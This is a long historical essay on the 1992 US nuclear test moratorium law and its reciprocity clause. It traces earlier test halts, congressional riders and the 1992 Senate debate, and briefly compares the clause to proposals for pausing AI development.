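# The 1992 US Nuclear Test Moratorium Law and Its Reciprocity Clause

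## Nuclear testing and the earlier attempts to stop it, 1958–1991

Section 507 of Public Law 102-377 stopped US nuclear weapons testing in 1992. President George H. W. Bush signed it on 2 October as part of an annual spending bill for energy and water projects, and most accounts call it the Hatfield–Exon–Mitchell amendment after its Senate sponsors. It halted all tests for nine months, allowed up to 15 more under strict conditions, and barred underground tests after 30 September 1996 unless a foreign state tested after that date. That exception, the reciprocity clause, made a US legal duty depend on what other governments did. Anyone drafting a law to pause the development of artificial intelligence faces the same difficulty, because a government that stops wants to know what happens if its rival does not.

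Reciprocity was an old idea by 1992. President Dwight Eisenhower had made a test halt conditional on Soviet restraint in 1958. From the mid-1980s, members of Congress repeatedly tried to attach the same kind of condition to American weapons programmes, and one of those attempts became law.

### Why states test, and how others find out

A nuclear test is a nuclear explosion that a state sets off to learn how a device behaves. Its yield, or strength, is measured in kilotons, each equal to the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. The most obvious reason to test is to try out a new design. Once a design is in service, reliability tests check that it works as designed, and safety tests check that a warhead will not explode or scatter plutonium by accident. Weapons-effects tests expose satellites, missiles and other equipment to blast and radiation to see what survives. The Congressional Research Service's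 2016 briefing *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* cites a count by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, of 1,030 American tests, 715 Soviet, 210 French, and 45 each for Britain and China.

Safety was a particular concern for legislators. The Congressional Record for the 1992 Senate debate includes a government list of 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons. None caused a nuclear explosion, but conventional explosives detonated in several, and the accidents at Palomares in Spain and Thule in Greenland spread nuclear material widely. In a statement included in the same debate, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory said that most warheads in the planned stockpile lacked explosives that resist accidental detonation and plutonium cores that withstand a fuel fire, and that adding these features required tests. Although the accidents were real, Livermore conducted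 nuclear tests and so had an interest in saying that more were needed.

Nobody can hide a large underground test, because the explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward in every direction and sends out seismic waves that instruments thousands of kilometres away can record. Seismologists locate the source by comparing arrival times at several stations, and they tell an explosion from an earthquake by the mix of waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces more side-to-side shaking and stronger surface waves than an explosion with an equally strong first pulse. The size of the signal also gives a rough yield. Smaller explosions are harder to detect and identify because small earthquakes are common and because soft rock or a large cavity muffles the blast. Most arguments about verification between 1958 and 1991 concerned these small events and whether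 to allow foreign inspectors or instruments near the test sites to settle doubtful cases.

### The moratorium of 1958–1961

Fallout made testing a public issue. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded at Bikini atoll in the Pacific with a force of about 15 megatons, almost double the prediction, and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat developed radiation sickness, as Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* recounts from a State Department history. Pressure for a halt grew, and on 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union, having just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop testing. That summer Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva and agreed that a control system could monitor compliance with a ban.

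In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, Eisenhower (1958) offered that if the other nuclear powers agreed to negotiate, the United States would suspend its tests for one year from the start of the talks, "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union". Under the eventual agreement, the United States would renew the suspension each year if the inspection system was working and other disarmament measures were making progress. The talks opened on 31 October 1958. The United States stopped testing that day, leaving a test series unfinished, and Britain also stopped.

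The Soviet Union went on testing for a few days at a second site, so Eisenhower's condition for ending the US suspension was met within a week. In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower announced on 7 November that the Soviet action "relieves the United States from any obligation" under its offer. He said the United States would continue the suspension anyway, "for the time being", but warned that he would have to reconsider if the Soviet Union did not soon do the same. The Soviet tests allowed him to resume testing but did not require him to, and with negotiations a week old he saw more to gain from waiting.

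Over the next year the technical agreement broke down. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting* from December 1959, Secretary of State Christian Herter told colleagues that the Geneva experts had based their estimate of how well their system could detect underground tests largely on a single underground shot. Another entry in the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament* documents for that month summarises a telegram in which the physicist Harold Brown told John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, that foolproof detection was impossible and that the United States should resume testing. Politicians had begun to argue publicly for resuming tests. Time reported that Nelson Rockefeller, the Republican governor of New York, wanted to restart them underground so that the country would not fall behind.

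Eisenhower let the promise lapse but did not resume testing. Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, declared on 29 December that the voluntary halt would end with the year, that the United States considered itself "free to resume nuclear weapons testing", and that it would give notice before any test. The earlier conditional pledge had given way to a commitment only to give notice, but the halt held for another twenty months. France exploded its first bomb in February 1960, which did not change the American position because the original offer had named only the Soviet Union. In May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit at which the leaders might have signed a test ban collapsed.

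The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline* dates the Soviet resumption of testing to August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, and the American one to September. On 30 October the Soviet Union set off a 58-megaton bomb, the largest human-made explosion ever. No treaty prohibited either government from testing, and Washington had said publicly twenty months before the Soviet resumption that it was no longer bound by the moratorium.

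### The treaties of 1963, 1968 and 1974

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It permits them underground if the radioactive debris stays inside the borders of the testing state. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union met in Moscow that July hoping for a complete ban, but they could not agree on inspections. They set aside underground tests, which were the hardest to verify, and finished negotiating the rest in ten days. The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, and testing continued underground.

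The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty committed states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them, and the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament. It repeats the aim of ending "all test explosions of nuclear weapons for all time" but sets no date for doing so. Non-nuclear states have pressed for an end to testing ever since.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground weapons tests by the United States and the Soviet Union to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. A companion treaty of 1976 set the same limit for explosions for peaceful purposes such as excavation. Neither entered into force until 1990. President Jimmy Carter preferred to negotiate a complete ban and came close to one, but according to the Congressional Research Service, he gave way to arguments that the country needed tests to keep old weapons reliable and to develop new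 ones. His successor, Ronald Reagan, doubted that the United States could measure the yields of Soviet tests well enough to verify compliance with the 150-kiloton limit.

### The Soviet moratorium of 1985–1987

In late July 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, announced that his country would stop testing on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined. On the day of the announcement, the White House responded by inviting Soviet experts to the Nevada test site to measure an American explosion with their own instruments (Reagan Library, 1985). The administration wanted reliable measurement in place before any limit on testing. Soviet officials saw the invitation as an attempt to make them endorse the tests they wanted to end. One of them, Georgi Kornienko, asked why Soviet experts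 should travel to America and "consecrate by their presence" the explosions there (Los Angeles Times, 1985).

Verification was only part of Washington's objection. Reagan also said the United States lagged behind in perfecting advanced weapons and would join a permanent ban only once it had caught up, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan not ready yet*. No inspection scheme could have met that objection. By November Gorbachev was speaking of a ban with some form of international verification, but the United States did not change its position.

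The Christian Science Monitor's *Ins and outs of Gorbachev's nuclear test ban* describes the extensions. In January 1986 Gorbachev extended the halt to 31 March, and shortly before that date he changed its terms so that it would last until the next American test. The Americans tested on 10 April, and the Soviet news agency announced the next day that the moratorium was over. No Soviet test followed, however, and after the Chernobyl reactor accident later that month Gorbachev extended the halt to August, and later to 1 January 1987. Like Eisenhower in 1958, he continued his moratorium after his rival had met his condition for ending it, because the halt still served him.

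Gorbachev had written to the leaders of six non-aligned states that his country had "paid a certain price" in military and economic terms for halting its nuclear tests. In December 1986 a Soviet statement, reported by the Los Angeles Times (1986), counted 24 American tests since the halt began, four of them unannounced, and warned that unilateral restraint could not last indefinitely. Moscow again said it would end its halt after the first American test of the new year. The United States tested in February 1987. The House Democratic caucus unanimously condemned the test, and this time the Soviet Union resumed testing after a halt of 18 months.

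### Riders, and the ban on anti-satellite tests

If a president refused to join a testing moratorium, Congress could still write one into a bill. The Constitution allows money to be drawn from the Treasury only through an appropriation made by law, so Congress can stop an activity by refusing to fund it. Each year Congress passes authorisation acts, which set the terms of programmes, and appropriations acts, which supply the money. A policy rule attached to an appropriations act is called a rider. The president cannot strike out a rider; he must accept it or veto the whole bill, including the funds for the agencies it covers. Money for nuclear testing came through the annual energy and water bill because the Department of Energy built and tested the warheads.

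Section 8097 of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 99-190 Joint Resolution* (1985), an omnibus spending law that Reagan signed on 19 December, stopped a major weapons programme. A few lines later, much smaller riders forbid the Air Force to install one particular printing press and forbid the Navy to paint ships with a certain toxic compound until the Environmental Protection Agency clears it.

The weapon was a small homing missile that an F-15 fighter carried to high altitude and fired at satellites. Congress had begun with a softer condition. For 1985 it barred tests against objects in space until 1 March and then allowed up to three, once the president had certified that, among other things, he was negotiating in good faith for limits on such weapons. Reagan met this condition easily because it depended on his own account of his diplomacy. He sent the certificate in August 1985, and on 13 September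 the missile destroyed an ageing research satellite.

In June 1985 the House voted 229 to 193 to bar American tests against targets in space for as long as the Soviet Union refrained from similar tests. The Senate's rival text would have let the president test without limit if he certified that he was trying to negotiate. The House's approach prevailed in the conference committee, which reconciles the two chambers' versions of a bill. Section 8097 forbids the use of funds "appropriated by this Act or any other Act" for a test against an object in space until the president certifies that the Soviet Union has conducted, after 3 October 1985, "a test against an object in space of a dedicated anti-satellite weapon".

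The carefully drafted provision named the Soviet Union, set a start date and specified who would declare that the condition had been met. The word "dedicated" also excluded Soviet systems that might damage a satellite but had another main purpose, such as the missile interceptors around Moscow. The Soviet Union held no such test, so the ban stayed in force. It had to be renewed each year. In August 1986 the House voted 222 to 197 to renew it, but the Senate rejected a similar extension by 55 to 43. The conference again kept the ban.

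The Reagan White House's paper *The U.S. Anti-Satellite (ASAT) Program* (1987) argued against the ban on the grounds that reciprocity had preserved a Soviet lead. The Soviets had tested their system for years and had it in service, whereas the American missile had hit one object in space. The Soviets could stop testing without losing that lead, and the paper argued that they would go on refraining for as long as it served their purposes "by tying our hands". This is a serious objection to any conditional halt, because the side that is ahead when the halt begins has every reason to honour it. Supporters could answer that an American weapon would have given the Soviets cause to improve theirs, and that the United States had more to lose from a contest in destroying satellites. The president did not persuade the House, which backed the ban again in May 1987.

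### The House votes on nuclear tests, 1986–1988

Success with satellites encouraged the House to try the same method on nuclear explosions. It first passed a nonbinding resolution, by 268 to 148 in February 1986, urging Reagan to seek ratification of the 1974 and 1976 treaties and to reopen talks on a complete ban. Reagan objected that the treaties first needed better verification.

On 8 August 1986 the House went further and voted 234 to 155 for an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill. It would have barred American tests above one kiloton from 1 January 1987, provided the Soviet Union held no tests and both countries accepted monitoring equipment on their territory. If the Soviets refused any of these terms, the president could certify this to Congress and ignore the ban. The Los Angeles Times' *House OKs Atom Test Moratorium* (1986) called it the first binding test ban that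 either chamber had approved. The Arms Control Association lists it as a non-binding resolution with 224 votes in favour, but the roll call in Voteview's *Key Vote 99th Congress > House > Vote 726* supports the newspaper. Most reports describe a one-year ban, but The Texas Observer (1986) gives an end date of 30 September 1987, the close of the fiscal year, which makes it nine months.

Les Aspin, the moderate Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee, presented the amendment as a way to test whether Gorbachev meant what he said: "Let's call the cards on them." The monitoring it required had become realistic, since Moscow had already agreed to let the Natural Resources Defense Council place three seismic monitors at one of its test sites. Richard Gephardt, a Democrat from Missouri, argued that a halt would lock in an American lead because American weapons were more accurate. The administration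 opposed the amendment partly because it would have stopped work on a nuclear-powered X-ray laser for missile defence. In an August statement, Reagan added that a year without tests would leave the armed forces with weapons "whose safety and reliability could not be ascertained" (Reagan Library, 1986).

By October the House had moved its arms control provisions into an omnibus bill to fund the government, which was due to run out of money at midnight on Friday the 10th. Reagan was to meet Gorbachev in Reykjavik that weekend. Jim Wright, the House majority leader, suggested putting off the decision on nuclear tests until March. Reagan refused in a letter of 8 October, arguing that the Soviets might delay serious talks if they expected better terms from Congress than from him (Reagan Library, 1986). A rider on a funding bill usually puts pressure on the president, but the Democrats knew that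 a shutdown during the summit would hurt the House more than him.

Reagan and the House reached a deal on the Friday. According to the statement his spokesman read in Reykjavik (Reagan Library, 1986), Reagan would ask the next Senate, as a first order of business, to approve the 1974 and 1976 treaties. If the Soviets had not accepted better verification by then, he would still submit the treaties, but with a reservation keeping them out of force until they could be verified. After ratification, he would propose talks on limiting and ultimately ending tests, step by step and alongside a programme to eliminate nuclear weapons. In exchange, the House dropped its test ban and its demand that he keep to the limits of SALT II, an unratified 1979 arms treaty, but the anti-satellite ban stayed in place.

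Before the Reykjavik summit, the House gave up a one-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, which had a start date, in exchange for a promise about a 150-kiloton limit. Thomas O'Neill, the Speaker, explained that Congress could not sit at the bargaining table. "Now your hands are untied, Mr. President," said Norman Dicks, a Democrat from Washington state, in the Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit*. "We expect results!" The anti-satellite ban probably fared better because it was already law, so keeping it changed nothing on the eve of the talks, and because it affected only one programme and needed no inspectors on Soviet soil.

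The House tried twice more. On 19 May 1987 it voted 234 to 187 for an amendment by Patricia Schroeder of Colorado to prohibit tests above one kiloton in fiscal year 1988, "provided that the Soviet Union observes the same limitation", according to Voteview's summary. Each side would have had to admit the other's inspectors. The Soviets had resumed testing by then, so they would have had to stop again to meet the condition, whereas in 1986 they had only needed to continue their pause. In the spring of 1988 the House passed a similar amendment to the 1989 defence bill by 214 to 186, which also restricted the small tests still allowed to designated areas. John Kasich, an Ohio Republican, objected in the Los Angeles Times (1988) that it "would undercut our negotiators" in Geneva. Neither amendment became law. The majority had shrunk from 79 votes to 28 in two years, and the House still had the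 support of neither the Senate nor the president.

The next push came from inside the Soviet Union, where the Kazakh poet Olzhas Suleimenov founded a movement in February 1989 against the test site near Semipalatinsk. Protests forced Moscow to cancel 11 of the 18 tests it had scheduled for that year. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty entered into force in December 1990 with the stronger verification Reagan had wanted. A month later, at a conference on amending the 1963 treaty to ban all tests, the United States made clear it would block the amendment. The Semipalatinsk site closed on 29 August 1991, and on 5 October Gorbachev announced another one-year moratorium and invited the United States to join it.

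## How the law passed, October 1991 to October 1992

Gorbachev's one-year halt outlasted the Soviet Union, which broke up in December 1991. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, continued the halt but also prepared for its end. In the Congressional Record, Claiborne Pell, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said Yeltsin had announced in February 1992 that he would ready the Arctic test site at Novaya Zemlya if the United States did not stop testing. Yeltsin's decree ordered tunnels for two to four explosions a year. In May his minister of atomic energy, Victor Mikhailov, said that the United States had "the last word" and that Russia would otherwise resume testing in 1993.

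On 8 April 1992, President François Mitterrand suspended French nuclear tests in the South Pacific until the end of the year. He also wrote to the leaders of the other nuclear powers to ask them to do the same. In July he warned that France would resume testing if they refused.

Britain tested only in Nevada, so an American halt would stop British tests too. That left China, which had held its largest underground test that spring. Some witnesses had told the Foreign Relations Committee that China would stop if the United States did. Paul Simon, an Illinois Democrat, repeated this to the Senate but admitted that it might not be true. Congressional supporters of a moratorium now had a deadline, because the Russian halt ran out in October and the French one at the end of the year.

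### The House votes, and Bush offers a limit

Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, and George Mitchell of Maine, the Democratic majority leader, had proposed a Senate bill, S. 2064, to stop American tests for one year unless Russia tested during that time. Senators variously said the bill had 52 or 53 sponsors, which was a majority of the chamber where the test bans of the 1980s had failed.

The House voted first, on 4 June 1992, adopting by 237 to 167 an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill by Mike Kopetski, an Oregon Democrat. *Nuclear Weapons Testing Moratorium* (1992), a guide to the vote by the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, describes the amendment as stopping tests for a year unless the president certified that a former Soviet republic had held one. The majority of 70 was close to that for the 1986 amendment and far above that for the 1988 one.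 The new text was stricter than both, which had allowed explosions below one kiloton.

Two weeks later, Bush and Yeltsin agreed in Washington on deep cuts in their arsenals. Three days after the announcement, the United States set off a nuclear explosion in Nevada, giving the administration's critics a grievance. The Los Angeles Times' *Reduced Nuclear Threat Has Congress Fired Up Over Tests* reported that Yeltsin, who could hardly afford to test, had told congressional leaders he was disappointed that Bush would not stop. Mitchell publicly attacked the test's timing.

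The moratorium was unlikely to become law through the defence bill. Bush's advisers were already urging him to veto the bill over many other provisions, and the 237 votes in the House fell well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The House therefore also put a moratorium into the energy and water spending bill, which funded the tests. This version barred the Department of Energy from testing for any purpose during the coming fiscal year unless the former Soviet Union tested.

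In July Bush announced his own policy. For the next five years the United States would hold at most six tests a year, no more than three of them above 35 kilotons, and only to keep its remaining weapons safe and reliable. Harry Reid, a Nevada Democrat who opposed the moratorium, told the Senate that the policy had already led the government to cancel a test planned for September, because the test's main purpose was not safety.

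The limit required little further change. The United States was already conducting only about six tests a year, and more than half of American tests were already below 35 kilotons, according to an Arizona newspaper editorial that one senator put into the record. Mitchell said the new policy was the same as the old one. The new policy also had no end date. Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, had told three Democratic senators that the country would keep testing for as long as it had nuclear weapons, whatever other states did.

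This disagreement was more basic than the one over numbers. If a nuclear arsenal always needs tests, a reciprocal moratorium makes no sense, because the need remains even when a rival stops testing. Supporters of the moratorium had to show that American tests were either unnecessary or close to finished.

### Hatfield, Mitchell and Exon make a deal

By the time the spending bill reached the Senate floor, the Appropriations Committee had replaced the House's moratorium with a weaker rule that allowed tests only for safety and required the president to certify to Congress before each one that it served the national interest. J. Bennett Johnston, the Louisiana Democrat who managed the bill, defended the rule as a halt to everything except safety tests. Mitchell called it a "pseudomoratorium". Bush had already said that continued testing was in the national interest, so he could make the certification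 whenever he wanted.

Hatfield and Mitchell wanted to restore the one-year halt, but they lacked the support of James Exon, a Nebraska Democrat who chaired the Armed Services subcommittee on nuclear forces. Exon had visited the Nevada test site twice and received classified briefings from the weapons laboratories. He opposed the House bill and S. 2064 because he thought the staff in Nevada would take a one-year halt with nothing to follow it as a sign that the site was about to close. He expected that the best of them would leave and the country would lose the means to make its warheads safer.

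But he also wanted testing to end. His subcommittee had drafted a phase-out, and Mitchell said all the Democrats on the full Armed Services Committee supported it. The full committee could not agree on a text and left the matter to the Senate floor.

The three senators reached a basic agreement on the afternoon of Friday 31 July and brought it to the floor on Monday. Hatfield and Mitchell got an immediate halt to testing, though for nine months instead of twelve. Exon got up to 15 tests after the halt, mostly to prove safety improvements, before a permanent end to testing on 30 September 1996. Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat who had favoured the one-year halt, joined as a sponsor.

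The amendment gave supporters of a one-year pause a date for the end of all American testing, which S. 2064 had never contained. It also added a pause to the start of Exon's phase-out, which responded to the Russian and French testing halts before they expired. Exon told the Senate that the laboratories' experts considered 10 to 15 safety tests more than enough, and that he doubted the country would need the few reliability tests the amendment allowed.

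Opponents first complained about the speed of the deal. Johnston said that he had not seen the text before that afternoon. Pete Domenici, a Republican from New Mexico, home of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, protested that in 72 hours a one-year moratorium had turned into a permanent programme for all American testing, and that this was being done on a spending bill. Exon conceded that the Armed Services Committee was the more natural place for such a law, but pointed out that no Congress can bind a later one.

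### What supporters expected from a halt

The debate on 3 August 1992 lasted most of an afternoon. Supporters mainly argued that a moratorium would help limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty were due to decide in 1995 whether to extend it, and states without nuclear weapons were still pressing for a test ban.

Mitchell gave the example of the treaty's 1990 review conference, where Mexico and other states had insisted on a ban on further tests and the deadlock had blocked two improvements to international inspection. One would have let inspectors examine undeclared sites, which would have been useful in Iraq before the Gulf War. Levin quoted a statement, which the United States had accepted at that conference, that a test ban would make "the single most important contribution" to strengthening the barriers against proliferation.

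Opponents pointed to other countries. Robert Smith, a New Hampshire Republican, said that Saddam Hussein and Kim Il-sung were not waiting to see whether the Americans tested. Reid argued that India and Pakistan feared each other and China, and that an American example was unlikely to stop the Pakistani programme when cutting off aid had not. This was a fair reply to Simon and others who hoped to shame would-be nuclear states into restraint, but it did not answer Mitchell's point about Mexico, which had no bomb programme and whose vote mattered for inspections. Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, and Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, did address that point in a newspaper article that Domenici submitted, calling Mexico's objection obsolete now that the arms race was over. Their argument would have helped only if Mexico agreed with it.

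Supporters also wanted a halt to strengthen Yeltsin against officers who hoped to rebuild the arsenal. Mitchell said that Yeltsin had reportedly agreed to let his military resume testing at the end of the year if the United States did not respond. But Reid saw the same preparations at Novaya Zemlya as proof that Russia and France would test again whatever the United States did, since they too had to keep their weapons safe. Nobody in the Senate could settle who was right, but Russia had stated a condition that Congress could meet by halting tests for nine months.

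Mitchell cited a poll in which 72 per cent of Americans wanted their country to stop testing, either unconditionally or while it sought a wider ban. Only 7 per cent shared the administration's position that testing should continue regardless of what other nations did. William Cohen, a Maine Republican, did not dispute the numbers, but he expected a different result if the pollster had asked whether people wanted to stop even if that left warheads unsafe. His objection had some merit, because the poll could not show how people would weigh a risk it had not mentioned. But his own question assumed that a halt would leave warheads unsafe, which was in dispute.

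Several supporters reminded the Senate of Reagan's 1986 promise of talks, which had produced no results. In September 1990, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had assured senators that the delay in resuming talks would not last years. Mitchell concluded that the administration would accept further limits only if Congress imposed them.

### Did the weapons need tests to stay safe?

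Almost everyone accepted some tests for safety. The argument concerned how many, how soon and for how long.

Johnston opened by describing a September 1980 accident in which a B-52 loaded with nuclear missiles caught fire on the runway at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and burned for hours. The missiles, called SRAM-A, had none of the three modern safety features: the safer explosive and the fire-resistant core that Livermore wanted, and an electrical system that isolates the detonators from stray current. The wind happened to blow along the aircraft, which kept the flames away from the missiles. An expert had told the Appropriations Committee that if the wind had blown across the aircraft, the result could have been worse than Chernobyl.

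Cohen relied on a December 1990 report by a panel that the House had set up to study the safety of the stockpile, led by the physicist Sidney Drell. The panel found that only a quarter of American warheads contained the safer explosive, and that most would need changes to meet the government's standards. It estimated that cleaning up after an accident would cost at least half a billion dollars. A year of nuclear testing cost about that much, and Simon wanted to spend part of the testing money on Indian schools and clinics and use the rest to reduce the deficit.

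Hatfield replied by quoting the administration. In March 1992 Robert Barker, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, had testified that the services had reviewed their missiles and found insufficient evidence "to warrant our changing either warheads or propellants". Hatfield reasoned that a nine-month delay would not hold up new safety features if the government had no plan to fit them.

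Johnston immediately noticed that Barker had been speaking only of ballistic missiles, and asked whether his statement also covered cruise missiles and bombs dropped from aircraft. Hatfield turned to another document, in which the military graded every warhead and rated none below C. Alan Cranston, a California Democrat, went further than Hatfield and concluded from Barker's testimony that the country needed no safety tests at all. The testimony could not support this conclusion, because a finding that the ballistic missiles were acceptable did not show that the SRAM-A was.

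Opponents also had to explain why a government so worried about safety had done so little about it. The Trident submarine missile carried warheads with ordinary explosive rather than a safer, heavier kind, because the Navy had judged the risk small and the extra weight would have shortened the missile's range. Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts said that officials had told the public for 40 years that the weapons were safe, and had changed their minds only once the Cold War no longer gave them a reason to test.

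Estimates of how many tests the work required differed by a factor of ten. According to Department of Energy figures, seven of the nine warhead types in the future stockpile needed improvements, which would take 40 tests or more in total. Ray Kidder, a physicist at Livermore, told the Foreign Relations Committee that about four would be enough. Much of the difference came from what each proposed to build. The department assumed it would redesign each type separately and certify it with at least five tests. Kidder wanted to replace the less safe warheads with safer ones the laboratories had already developed, and to test only the adaptation of one of them to the Trident missile.

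The amendment allowed 15 tests, a number between these estimates, though Cohen calculated that only nine would remain for safety if the president used one test a year for reliability and gave Britain another each year. Nine was enough for Kidder's plan but far too few for the department's, so the limit forced a choice between the two plans even though the amendment mentioned neither.

Pell and Christopher Dodd of Connecticut supported the amendment but thought it allowed too many tests. Dodd said that others had dramatically overstated the need for them. He reminded his colleagues that the amendment let Congress disapprove each year's programme, and hoped it would use that power.

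### Did they need tests to stay reliable?

The opponents' best data concerned reliability. Smith and Reid described the 14 tests the United States held in fiscal years 1991 and 1992. One gave a yield almost ten times lower than its designers had predicted. In two others the primary, the first stage of the weapon, produced about half the expected force, and in a fourth the total yield was 16 per cent below the prediction. Smith said scientists still could not explain some of these results. He argued that if experts with the world's best computers made errors this large, they could not vouch for a warhead without exploding one.

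These failures prove less than the senators claimed, because none of the senators said whether the devices were warheads in service or new designs. A surprise in an experimental device reveals little about a weapon that has already worked. Exon said that after more than 820 explosions the country had no compelling need to test extensively for reliability.

Richard Bryan, the other Nevada Democrat, said that of the 41 weapon types the United States had deployed since 1958, 14 had needed corrections after they were ready for use, and that nuclear tests had either revealed the fault or confirmed the repair. Kidder had reviewed 14 such cases in 1987 and concluded that they had "little, if any, relevance" to keeping the existing stockpile reliable. In 1992 he said that this was still true. Mitchell added that designers had found the flaws by noticing factors they had overlooked, and that the United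 States had conducted no reliability tests from 1964 to 1981.

Two of Reid's examples were harder to dismiss. During the moratorium of 1958–1961, a fatal production accident led scientists to change the explosive in the W52, the warhead of a short-range missile called the Sergeant. They relied on calculations and put the altered warhead into service without testing it. When they tested it two years after the moratorium ended, it failed. In the second example, a new analysis in 1988 suggested that the W79 artillery shell, of which several hundred were in Europe, might explode if something struck it in the wrong place. Two underground tests confirmed the danger, and repair teams disabled the shells in place.

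The W52 shows the danger of altering a warhead without testing the result, but it gives no reason to test an unaltered one. It therefore supported Exon's plan to make the safety changes first, test them, and then stop testing. The W79 was a harder case for him because new calculations had revealed a fault in a weapon that the government had already tested and approved. Under the amendment, nobody could have confirmed such a finding with a test after 1996. Even so, the calculations had come before any test to confirm the fault, and the government could have relied on them to withdraw or repair the shells.

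Three opponents, Smith, Reid and Strom Thurmond of South Carolina, also wanted to continue weapons-effects tests on satellites and communications equipment. The amendment did not provide for these tests, and its supporters hardly discussed them.

### The veto threats

While the senators spoke, the administration sent letters. Dick Cheney, the secretary of defence, wrote to Mitchell that the country would still have nuclear weapons after September 1996 and would still need to test them. He called it irresponsible to assume that no safety or reliability problem would ever appear after that date. He also believed that the amendment's required reports and certificates, and Congress's power to block tests, made it a moratorium in practice even in the years when it allowed testing. At the bottom he wrote by hand that he would recommend a veto.

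James Watkins, the secretary of energy, made the same threat. He warned that staff would leave the test site and that the government would find it hard to resume testing. He also complained that the 1996 date made no allowance for tests by other countries. Hatfield had already partly met this objection. After Cohen argued that a fixed end date would throw away American leverage, Hatfield added an exception in case Russia tested.

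Scowcroft wrote to Johnston that the amendment was "a clear path to a comprehensive nuclear test ban", a description its sponsors would have welcomed. Six tests were scheduled before the end of July 1993, and he objected that Congress would be interfering with the president's powers as commander-in-chief. Robert Dole, the Republican leader, took up this last point, saying that no senator was an expert on weapons design or carried the president's responsibility for the safety of the people who handled the weapons.

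Johnston worried more about the cost of waiting than about the constitution. His bill provided $383 million for testing, and he said close to 10,000 people worked on the tests in Nevada. The government would have to pay them for nine months without tests, since it could not dismiss them and expect them to return. Exon answered that safety tests take a long time to plan and that the staff would spend the months preparing them. Johnston never got a firm answer from the White House about which tests it would lose. He spoke of three safety tests over the nine months, while Scowcroft wrote of six tests without giving their purposes.

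### Nunn's objection and the vote

Sam Nunn of Georgia, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee, arrived late from a trip and pointed out a problem that neither side had discussed much. The amendment would stop all tests for nine months and end them permanently in 1996. Everyone now agreed that the safety tests had to take place before the 1996 cutoff, so the pause would use up time the programme needed. Nunn said the sponsors should either begin the tests at once or move the final date to 1997 or 1998.

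He was right about the tension, which came from the deal. The pause was meant to respond to Russia and France, and the testing period was meant to satisfy Exon. Together they left a little over three years for work that the Department of Energy thought would require 40 explosions. Nunn also doubted that 15 tests were enough and wanted the amendment to cover weapons-effects tests, but he announced that he would vote for it.

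Johnston came to the same decision in a different way. As manager of the bill, he could have moved to set the amendment aside, but instead he asked Hatfield whether the conference committee could still address Cheney's concerns. Hatfield said that the conference should consider the best information available but promised no particular result. On that basis, Johnston urged all senators to vote yes.

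The amendment passed by 68 votes to 26. The League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Testing Ban* (1992) records the same totals, with six senators absent. Mitchell said the Senate had never before voted for any limit on nuclear testing. The majority exceeded two-thirds, but it overstates support for the text as it stood. Nunn had listed several changes he wanted, and Johnston had told senators they could still improve the provision in conference or in the coming defence bill.

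The final law kept the pause, the number of tests and the end date. This left Nunn's objection unanswered and disappointed anyone who had voted yes in the hope of major changes. The law did widen the exception for a Russian test to cover a test by any foreign state.

### Why Bush signed

On 23 September 1992 the United States conducted its last nuclear test, code-named Divider, beneath the Nevada desert. Nine days later Bush signed the bill, although three of his most senior officials had urged him to veto it.

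The usual explanation for why Bush signed the bill is the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator that the government was building in Texas, his home state, at an estimated cost of more than $8 billion. He was up for re-election a month later. The House had refused to fund the collider, but the Senate bill contained $550 million for it. On the evening of 3 August, just before the vote on nuclear tests, the Senate defeated an attempt by Dale Bumpers of Arkansas to remove the money, by 62 votes to 32. Because the collider money and the test restrictions were in the same bill, Bush could not approve the project he wanted without accepting restrictions he opposed.

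In the debate, Phil Gramm, a Republican senator from Texas, gave the collider priority over nuclear testing. He needed time to speak for the collider, and Johnston gave him ten minutes from the time reserved for nuclear testing. Gramm opposed the test ban in a couple of sentences and spent the rest of his time on the accelerator. Watkins, meanwhile, was asking Bush to veto the collider's funds, even though his own department was building it.

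The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. None of the three officials mentioned the collider in their letters, and Bush had other reasons to sign. The fiscal year had begun on 1 October, and the bill funded the Department of Energy and water projects across the country. A veto would have held up that money in the last weeks of a campaign to defend a policy that very few voters supported, if Mitchell's poll was right.

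Fear of a veto override is a weaker explanation for Bush's decision to sign. The Senate had the votes to override, at least on paper, but Kopetski's 237 votes in the House were only about 59 per cent of those cast, short of the two-thirds needed in both chambers. Bush could probably have killed the provision if he had been willing to lose the rest of the bill for a time. The collider gave him more to lose, and it is reasonable to think that this mattered, but the evidence does not show that he would have vetoed the bill if it had not funded the collider.

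The rider put pressure on the president, which the House had failed to do before the Reykjavik summit in 1986. In 1992 there was no summit to disrupt, the Senate agreed with the House, and the president had more to lose from a delay than Congress did.

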